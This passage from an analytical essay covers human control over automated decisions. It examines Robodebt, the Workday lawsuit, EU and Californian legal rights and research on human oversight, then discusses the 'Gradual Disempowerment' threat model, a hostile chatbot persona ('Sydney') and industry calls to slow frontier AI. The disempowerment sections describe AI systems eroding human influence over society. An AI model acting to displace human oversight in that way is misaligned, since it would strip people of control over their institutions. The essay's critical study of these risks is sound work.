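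He holds that a legitimate public procedure must allow people to participate in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, he argues, because it leaves people less able to do either. This concern differs from privacy, since the patient might have agreed to every use of her data and still be unable to find out why the council refused her.

Danaher models the argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if experts would reach better decisions than everyone else, they may be unable to justify their rule in terms that other people can understand. Danaher thinks the same problem arises when a program makes the better decisions, and that it may be worse. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is space, so that unrelated products share a shelf.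 The workers know the system is meant to store goods efficiently, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them.

It is hard to say how much people need to understand about a system. Danaher thinks they must be able to scrutinise the factors that drive its results, which takes more than knowing its general purpose but doesn't require following every line of code. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and a new program usually works on top of many others.

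Reviewers would face the same obstacles, so Danaher doubts that human review can solve the problem. If only trained specialists can understand a system, he adds, reviewing it replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. One objection is that people already depend on experts to explain tax law or medical evidence. Danaher answers that this is a compromise societies should probably overcome if they can. That standard is too strict, because it would cast doubt on the legitimacy of much ordinary government. A weaker version of his premise is more plausible. The patient need not understand the scoring system herself, as long as an adviser or judge independent of the council can understand it on her behalf and get the decision changed.

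Danaher thinks the benefits of these systems may be large enough to make resisting them a mistake, but he is pessimistic because he finds no reliable way to keep the benefits without losing participation. However, opacity explains only part of what went wrong for the patient. An ordinary person could easily have understood the attendance record, the cut-off of 40 and the vague letter, but nobody told her about them.

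### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm an institution can do with a simple calculation. The scheme used rule-based automation, not modern AI. From about 2015 until November 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. According to *Crude and cruel*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, the department divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt against them.

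Suppose a woman earns 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging produces a different history:

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500 dollars in every fortnight

The scheme would therefore attribute 500 dollars of unreported income to each fortnight she spent on the benefit, or 6,500 dollars in all. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150 dollars a fortnight (a made-up rule, simpler than the real ones), she appears to owe:

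(500 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = 2,275 dollars

She owes nothing. The yearly total is correct, so anyone who checked only that would find no mistake. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns 500 dollars every fortnight, but it fails for people whose earnings vary, as those of many people on benefits do. Students are especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry.

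The woman then has to prove that the 500 dollars never existed. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. So she might need payslips that are several years old, perhaps from a business that has closed. If she can't find them, or doesn't reply, the debt stands. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department was supposed to exclude or help those it had marked as vulnerable, but it applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed.

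Some people did contest their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia also reports that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. Contesting a decision requires reaching someone who understands it and can change it, and these people had done so. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, so the department remained free to send the same letter to others. Chin and colleagues observe that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. Under Robodebt, officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, while the people who received its letters could at best get their own debts overturned.

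The scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A court approved the last large settlement in June 2026, more than six years after the department stopped averaging incomes. By then the affair had cost the government over 2.4 billion Australian dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

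Humans chose this method and kept using it, so they did not lose their authority to a machine. But automation made the method cheap enough to use on half a million people. If an official had spent half an hour on each case, the work would have taken 263,000 hours, or about 150 years for one full-time employee. The cost of staff time would probably have forced the department to choose its cases more carefully, and officials reading individual files might have noticed that the sums were wrong.

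### Rejected before two in the morning

Robodebt's victims knew which department to challenge, but Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, had more trouble finding out who had rejected him. He applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that handle applications through software from Workday, and he says all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI tools screen out applicants who are black, disabled or over 40.

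In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. She ruled that they had enough in common to sue together, but has not found that the software discriminates. Workday denies this and argues that employers make the hiring decisions. The company says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period the claim covers.

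Mobley's case shows why automated decisions can be hard to contest, whether or not he is right about discrimination. An employer he complains to can at most reconsider one application, and Workday's answer is that employers make the decisions. When a hundred employers that rely on the same system reject an applicant, they may all be repeating one judgment, whereas a hundred human recruiters would each have judged him separately, and some of their judgments would probably have differed.

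### What the law provides

Legislators and judges have responded with several rights, which would do different things for the patient. She might want notice that a machine is involved, an explanation of the result, the right to refuse automated treatment, a review by a human, or the reversal of a bad decision.

| Law or ruling | Notice | Explanation | Refusal | Human review | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
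| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Yes | Yes, of the logic involved | Yes, with three exceptions | Yes, under two of the exceptions | A right to contest, with no promised result |
| SCHUFA ruling (2023) | As Article 22 | As Article 22 | As Article 22 | As Article 22 | As Article 22 |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling (2025) | No | Yes, of how her data led to the result | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | No | Yes, by the organisation's own overseer | The overseer must be able to override the system |
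| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, with exceptions | Sometimes, in place of refusal | The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 7 | No | No | No | No | No |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises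 such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A council is more likely to act under a statute than under a contract, so someone contesting its decision may have to rely on the safeguards in that statute.

The word "solely" creates a larger gap. The council's official signs off every refusal, so the council could claim that no decision is solely automated. European data protection authorities have long held that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but the patient would have to show that the official's sign-off was only a token gesture.

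The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA had only produced the score, and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, the council's scoring system might fall under Article 22 even though an official approves the result. The court did not say how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score, and an outsider may find that reliance hard to prove.

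A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

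An explanation of this kind could help the patient a great deal. If the council had to tell her that missing two appointments would have given her a score of 45, she could argue that it was penalising her for attending. But she would still need someone with the power to act on her argument.

These rights may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Commission argues that this would make the law clearer, and people would keep the right to human intervention. The change would still matter because it would replace people's right not to be subject to such decisions with a conditional permission for organisations to make them. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has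 already relaxed its version of these rules in a 2025 act, although people there can still ask for human intervention.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used in employment, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the act's explicit mention of automation bias. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation to explain the part such a system played in a decision that harmed her. However, the powers in Article 14 belong to the council's official, and neither article gives her a right to refuse or to have the decision reversed. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, people are unlikely to get much use from Article 86 before December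 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. They must tell people beforehand, explain the result on request, and usually let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules don't apply if a human was properly involved in the decision, meaning someone who knew how to interpret the output, considered other relevant information and could have decided otherwise. The official with seven minutes per case might fail that test, but the rules wouldn't cover a council because they apply only to businesses.

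In September 2026 California also banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. The ban requires a human to take part in the decision before the dismissal, when it is still easy to change course, whereas most of the other rights help only afterwards. However, that person may simply agree with the AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The convention is one of the few legal texts to name autonomy as something AI could threaten, but Article 7 lets each state choose its own measures and gives individuals nothing they could claim. Other articles call for remedies and procedural safeguards. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only the states that ratify it.

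Probably none of these rights would have stopped Robodebt early. People received notice of their debts, the method was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and tribunal members used their power to reverse decisions. The scheme continued because nobody had to apply those reversals to other people's debts. Regulators enforcing the GDPR can order an organisation to stop using people's data in a certain way, which comes closer to what was needed. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia have a similar body to monitor automated decisions by government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

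### Whether human reviewers can do the job

Most of these laws rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. He concludes that the great majority of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably in the ways these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system.

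An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first of these claims. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Germans and Italians do timed sums and play a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. They used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems ignored both.

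The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose one of these people from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending to them. A fair system advised 474 of the professionals, a generic one advised 477, and 460 had no advice. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow its advice as the group with the fair system was to follow theirs.

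| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | The bias against men disappeared | The bias was not reduced |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. Yet the generic systems' small influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. A reviewer who often disagrees with a machine can therefore still pass on its bias, if the disagreements are unrelated to it.

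The experiment has limits. The participants earned a few euros, never met the applicants and didn't have to defend their choices to anyone. They also had a reason to discriminate, because their pay depended on the chosen applicant's performance, which the generic systems predicted with about 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.5. The researchers measured accuracy without a separate test set, so both figures may be too high. But real employers and lenders may also believe that discrimination is profitable. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A council official might likewise put the council's budget above their own view of fairness.

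Green's objection applies to a person who judges a case when the algorithm produces its result, but it is weaker against appeals. When the patient appeals, she tells the panel about her sister, which gives the panel a reason to look at her case that the official never had. The Australian tribunal members did their job well, which suggests that humans can correct automated decisions when they have new information, enough time and independence from the agency. But appeals only work if people make them, and many people who received Robodebt letters were unable to.

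A human reviewer may also end up protecting the institution more than the person affected by its decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After the reactor shut itself down, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not read the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had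 given them misleading instruments and that managers had ignored a recurring blockage and skimped on testing.

The benefits official who approves the decision to refuse the patient is in a similar position to the staff at the nuclear plant. If a newspaper takes up her case, the council can truthfully say that a trained member of staff made the final decision. It might discipline him without changing the cut-off, the supplier's choice of what to predict or the load of sixty cases a day. Tomašev and colleagues hold that proper delegation assigns authority along with responsibility. The official has the responsibility, but he can barely use his authority without enough time and information. He would deserve the blame if he had an hour for each case and ignored what the patient told him.

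### The case against human deciders

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that human deciders are no better. A benefits officer may dislike an applicant's accent without knowing it, and justify her decision with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with it. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automation protects minorities by limiting human discretion. Zarsky also suggests that privileged people may feel uneasy about algorithms because they expect human officials to favour them. The Joint Research Centre's experiment partly supports this reply, since the professionals discriminated without any AI, and a fair system removed one of their biases.

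A program is in one respect easier to examine for bias than a person, because an auditor can submit the same application a thousand times and change only the applicant's gender. A human officer would soon notice the repetition. Danaher warns that programmers can build their own prejudices into a system, but he agrees that they may be able to filter out much of the bias if they look for it. These checks are possible only if the institution allows them, and many institutions keep their systems secret.

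Comparing biases leaves out other advantages of human deciders. A biased officer affects only the people whose cases she handles, while a biased program applies the same bias across the country. An officer can also consider a fact that nobody planned for. If the patient mentions that her sister has moved away, a sympathetic clerk can write it down, but a program can't use it unless someone has included a field for it. Green describes this as a standing dilemma for benefit offices, courts and schools, which have to treat everyone alike and also respond to individual circumstances. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy, which error rates don't measure, among the aspects of fairness that human oversight might serve.

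The reply is therefore a fairly good argument against requiring humans to make every first decision, but a poor one against the right to contest decisions. People need to be able to appeal decisions by biased and secretive humans for the same reasons they need to appeal decisions by machines.

Green proposes moving much of the scrutiny earlier. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. This would give people some second-order authority, because they would help decide whether to involve a machine at all. The process would also be slow, and a supplier that replaces its model twice a year might have to seek approval repeatedly. A majority could also approve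 a system that works well for most people and badly for a few. But the council would have had to disclose that its software predicts missed appointments, and the patient, or somebody who drives a sister to hospital, could have objected before it scored anyone.

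## Competitive pressure and the choice of pace

A council adopts software through a single decision, so people can object before the software scores anyone. Many changes spread without a single decision. Each person or firm makes a sensible choice about its own work, and together these choices produce an arrangement that nobody chose and nobody can undo alone.

### A letter of application

Suppose many people are applying for similar jobs, and each has to send a letter. Each applicant values writing her own letter at 2, because she enjoys it or wants the letter to sound like her. An AI system would write a more polished letter, giving her a competitive edge of 5 over anyone who writes without it. These numbers are only illustrative. Because the edge is relative, what she gains depends on whether the other applicants use AI too.

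| | Nobody else uses AI | Everyone else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She uses AI | 5 | 0 |
| She writes for herself | 2 | −3 |

If nobody uses AI, each applicant gets 2 from writing her own letter. If only one applicant uses it, she gives up the 2 but gains the edge of 5. If everyone uses it, the edges cancel out and nobody gets the 2, so each ends up with 0. If only one applicant refuses, she keeps her 2 but falls 5 behind, which leaves her at −3.

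Every applicant does better by 3 if she uses AI, whatever the others do. So they all use it and each ends up with 0, when each would have had 2 if nobody had used it. Each made a free choice, and each can still go back to writing her own letters. But no applicant can choose for nobody to use AI, because she can decide only whether she uses it herself.

The intermediate cases explain why the applicants may not stop the process in time. If *p* is the share of applicants who use AI, their results are:

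User: 5 × (1 − *p*)

Non-user: 2 − 5 × *p*

Each applicant who switches to AI gains 3 and lowers the others' results by 5 in total, so the average result falls steadily from 2 to 0. Yet users remain better off than they would be without AI letters until *p* reaches 0.6. If the applicants voted on a ban when 55 per cent of them used AI, the users would be getting 2.25 each and would outvote the rest to defeat it. At 70 per cent, they would be getting 1.5 and would want the ban too, but by then employers may have reorganised their hiring around AI letters.

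Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees about what is wrong. An applicant who supports a ban still gains 3 by breaking it, so the group needs somebody who can enforce it. Employers hold the second-order authority here and could enforce a ban by having applicants write their letters in a supervised room, but they have little reason to care whether applicants enjoy writing.

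The result also depends on what people value. An applicant who valued her own letter at 6 would keep writing it. If AI also saved each applicant time worth 3, each would end up with 3 when everyone used it, up from 2 at the start. Someone applying in her second language may be delighted to give up the task. Competition can therefore spread a change that benefits everyone as easily as one that harms everyone, and which has happened cannot be inferred from how quickly people adopt it.

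### How refusal becomes expensive

Refusing to use AI can also become a greater disadvantage after everyone else has switched. Since an AI letter takes a minute, applicants might send a hundred applications where they used to send ten. Employers would then need software to read them, and that software might score letters higher if they are in the style that AI produces. If the edge from using AI grew from 5 to 8, the lone refuser would fall from −3 to −6. She might also no longer write well enough to enjoy it.

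Economists and historians use the term lock-in for a choice that becomes hard to reverse once people have built on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that lock-in often has less to do with technical superiority than with sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. Its example is railway gauge, the width of the track. Britain settled its "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846, while the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War. A railway company could in theory have built a different gauge, but its trains could not have run on its neighbours' lines. Lawmakers can end such a conflict, and the gauge they choose then becomes very expensive to change.

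Companies sometimes remove the choice themselves by adding AI features that users cannot turn off. In 2025 Google told users that they could not turn off AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, although they could select a filter that showed only web links. WhatsApp users could ignore the button for Meta's AI assistant but not remove it. These features take very little authority from anyone, since users can ignore them, but the company decides whether they appear.

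Offering people fewer options can do more harm than forcing a feature on them, because they may not notice what is missing. In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, a 2023 collection of expert predictions, the futurist Jamais Cascio describes people who can choose freely, but only among the options a system offers. The system may leave out an option because its designers thought it obviously wrong or because it was hard to code. Cascio thinks the loss can be minor as long as people can override the system and choose something else. Another contributor, Stephen Downes, doubts that they will be able to, because companies have no incentive to give individuals control. Both opinions predate most of today's AI products, and Downes overlooks the customers who might pay for control.

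In a survey that Pew published in April 2025, 55 per cent of American adults and 57 per cent of AI experts said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The answers do not show what people would give up to get it. This kind of control would also not help the applicants much, because each of them already controls her own letter.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

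*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Its hypothesis is that humans lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys anyone, as long as people and institutions keep following their own incentives.

The argument has six premises:

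1. The economy, culture and the state now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they need human labour and thought to function.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
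5. The three systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If all three drift away from human preferences together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The second and third premises work differently in each system.

| | Economy | Culture | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people steer it | Buying, striking, boycotting | Teaching, criticising, creating | Voting, protesting |
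| Why it needs them | They do the work and spend their wages | Ideas need human minds to survive and spread | They pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials |
| What AI could replace | Most paid work and many business decisions | The making, selection and spread of content | Tax from wages, policing, administration |
| Why institutions would let it | Firms with close human oversight lose to faster rivals | AI offers cheap entertainment and endless patience | Governments fear falling behind other governments |

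Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Shops stock coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mostly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work instead, firms will have less reason to produce what people want. Firms may also stop training people for tasks that AI might soon perform, which would make replacement more likely even before the AI is good enough.

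Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful cultural ideas have so far had a natural limit, because an ideology that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear with it. If AI systems could keep an idea in circulation, it could survive without healthy human believers. This is the most speculative of the three cases. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and users can now easily get other companies' models to imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney has done little harm.

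Countries that live on oil revenue offer evidence of how AI could affect the state. These "rentier states" depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on AI profits might be similar, and could also use AI to replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Elections could continue but have less and less influence over what the government does.

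The three systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate firms, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy coffee again, but they would depend for that income on a government that no longer relied on them for taxes.

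Disempowerment can be relative, where people live comfortably but have little say over where society is going, or absolute, where people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to see in ordinary statistics, since incomes, health and public services might all be improving.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and evidence from the oil states supports it only partly. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government has another source of money. Pensioners in many countries also have considerable political influence, though most no longer work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. No society has yet had a government that needed almost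 none of its people, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that speeds this slide but none that slows it. In his view this is technological determinism, which treats technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. People interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

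He adds that countries will change in different ways. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls how companies deploy AI far more tightly. He therefore thinks a range of outcomes, some of them violent, is more likely than a single "global and permanent" loss of influence. He also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, so serious conflict could begin before AI can replace them.

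Kulveit and colleagues anticipate both points. They suggest that a state with advanced AI might detect and suppress unrest before it had any effect. Countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence could also become weaker than those that do not, so countries face the same problem as the applicants. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues' remark that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

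Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power without resisting, but resistance can still fail. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The strike, the most effective weapon of the workers who came after them, works because employers need the strikers, and AI might remove that need. People would thus have the most power to resist early, when they have lost the least and have the least reason to be angry. His objection counts heavily against the claim that disempowerment is the natural result of present trends, but it is a weaker reason to expect that people who wait until the harm is obvious will be able to reverse it.

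### What large companies acknowledge

Large companies make many of these small replacements, so it matters whether they have noticed the risk. In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks they had earlier asked experts to rate.

Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk of loss of human agency, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 companies that the researchers drew at random from the next 900 did. The estimate for the largest thousand is therefore 0.4 per cent, although the true figure could be as high as about 3 per cent. Among the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and none acknowledged competitive dynamics, the risk that organisations racing for an advantage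 will release unsafe systems.

Companies may have been silent for several reasons. Saeri and colleagues suggest that firms report risks to their own finances and neglect those that harm others. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit, but a customer who gradually loses control over decisions seldom has grounds to sue. Companies with more responsibility for a risk did not acknowledge it more often. The experts had rated the responsibility of organisations that deploy AI for loss of agency at an average of 4.2 out of 5, and 96 of the 100 largest companies deploy AI.

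The study measured what companies acknowledge in public, so it may miss firms that protect their customers' choices without writing about it and count firms that write about those choices but do nothing. It found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but the firms rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so it is unclear how many addressed loss of agency. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time.

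Saeri and colleagues recommend standard reporting rules and cite evidence that British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after reporting became compulsory. But loss of agency has no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A company could report that share honestly and still not know whether its customers had lost anything they valued.

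### Attempts to slow down

AI developers face the same problem as the applicants. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated one, so that the option would exist. One signatory cautioned that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

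Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined calls for a slowdown in AI development in an essay on 12 September. Leaders of other large AI companies also supported a slowdown, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the three steps Amodei proposed. First, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, for which governments might have to relax competition law. Third, governments would seek a global agreement, above all with China, while guarding against secret cheating. Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause, so that a model that reached a certain level of capability could advance only if its developer had evidence that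 it was safe.

Governments were less enthusiastic about a slowdown. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions from policymakers. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert told the broadcaster CNA that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that by November the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

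Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building such a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Anthropic was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work, and would wait longer if it was dissatisfied in January. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei also proposed an American law that would let a regulator ban the release of models that were too dangerous. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system may become.

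These events give Jedlička some support. People inside the industry saw a danger and tried to slow it down, though so far their efforts have produced one short delay. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of leaving out this kind of feedback.

### What a slower pace would buy

The best argument for slowing down is that it gives people time to choose. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. But delaying training slows only the improvement of AI, so organizations could still adopt existing models. A clinic, for example, could replace its receptionists tomorrow with a model already on sale.

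In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested that chip makers stop producing chips that can train new models and make only chips that run existing ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who had in mind a pause of about ten years. During the pause, firms could keep handing decisions to the models they already had. People would still benefit, because the technology would not change while they studied it. A patient's consent would apply to a system that still existed, and a clinic could spend a year correcting a fault without the system being replaced in the meantime.

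Six weeks is far too short for that. Amodei's priorities for the extra time are also mostly technical: better operations, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), research into what happens inside models, and testing. A company that used the time well would release a safer model, but the people affected by it would have no more say than before. They would gain a say only if someone spent the time on public consultation, new rules and working alternatives.

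Delay also has victims. If a future model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, getting it six weeks late would cost over a thousand lives:

10,000 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,150

This assumes the whole benefit arrives six weeks late, which may be too pessimistic if hospitals need longer than that to prepare for the model anyway. But neither the people waiting for a treatment under the slower pace nor the clinic's patients under the faster one chose how fast to go. The case for delay is strongest where a mistake would be hard to undo, and weak for a medical tool that doctors could stop using next week.

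A developer that slows down alone also risks resembling the applicant who writes her own letter. Anthropic's delay suggests that its position is less desperate than hers. The company had raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days earlier and could probably withstand a six-week delay, but that is little evidence of whether it could withstand a year's delay. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

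The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that America's lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would help show whether competition is Amodei's real reason for objecting to a pause. An applicant who uses AI only because the others do would welcome a ban that bound them all, but one who prefers AI letters anyway would not. Amodei also objects that AI promises great benefits and that companies can build it safely, which suggests that he may be closer to the second applicant.

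China's suspicion is also understandable. An agreement to slow down tends to preserve the existing order, which suits whoever is ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also supports three American bills as ways to restrain China. A government that hears both proposals may reasonably doubt that the slowdown is only about safety.

### Who should decide

Letting AI companies set the pace would give them a great deal of unchecked power. Anthropic alone decided to delay its model and will decide when to resume. An agreement among several companies would be more effective but could also be more dangerous, since firms legally allowed to agree to slow down might use the agreement to keep out new competitors. Torreggiani and colleagues observe that the race between social media platforms benefited those who moved first and harmed people who had little say. Those people might have no more say in a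 coordinated slowdown.

Amodei partly agrees. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants the law to bind them. Until it does, the independent evaluators would be a partial check. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators who can publish their findings make a company easier to criticise, but they cannot make it stop.

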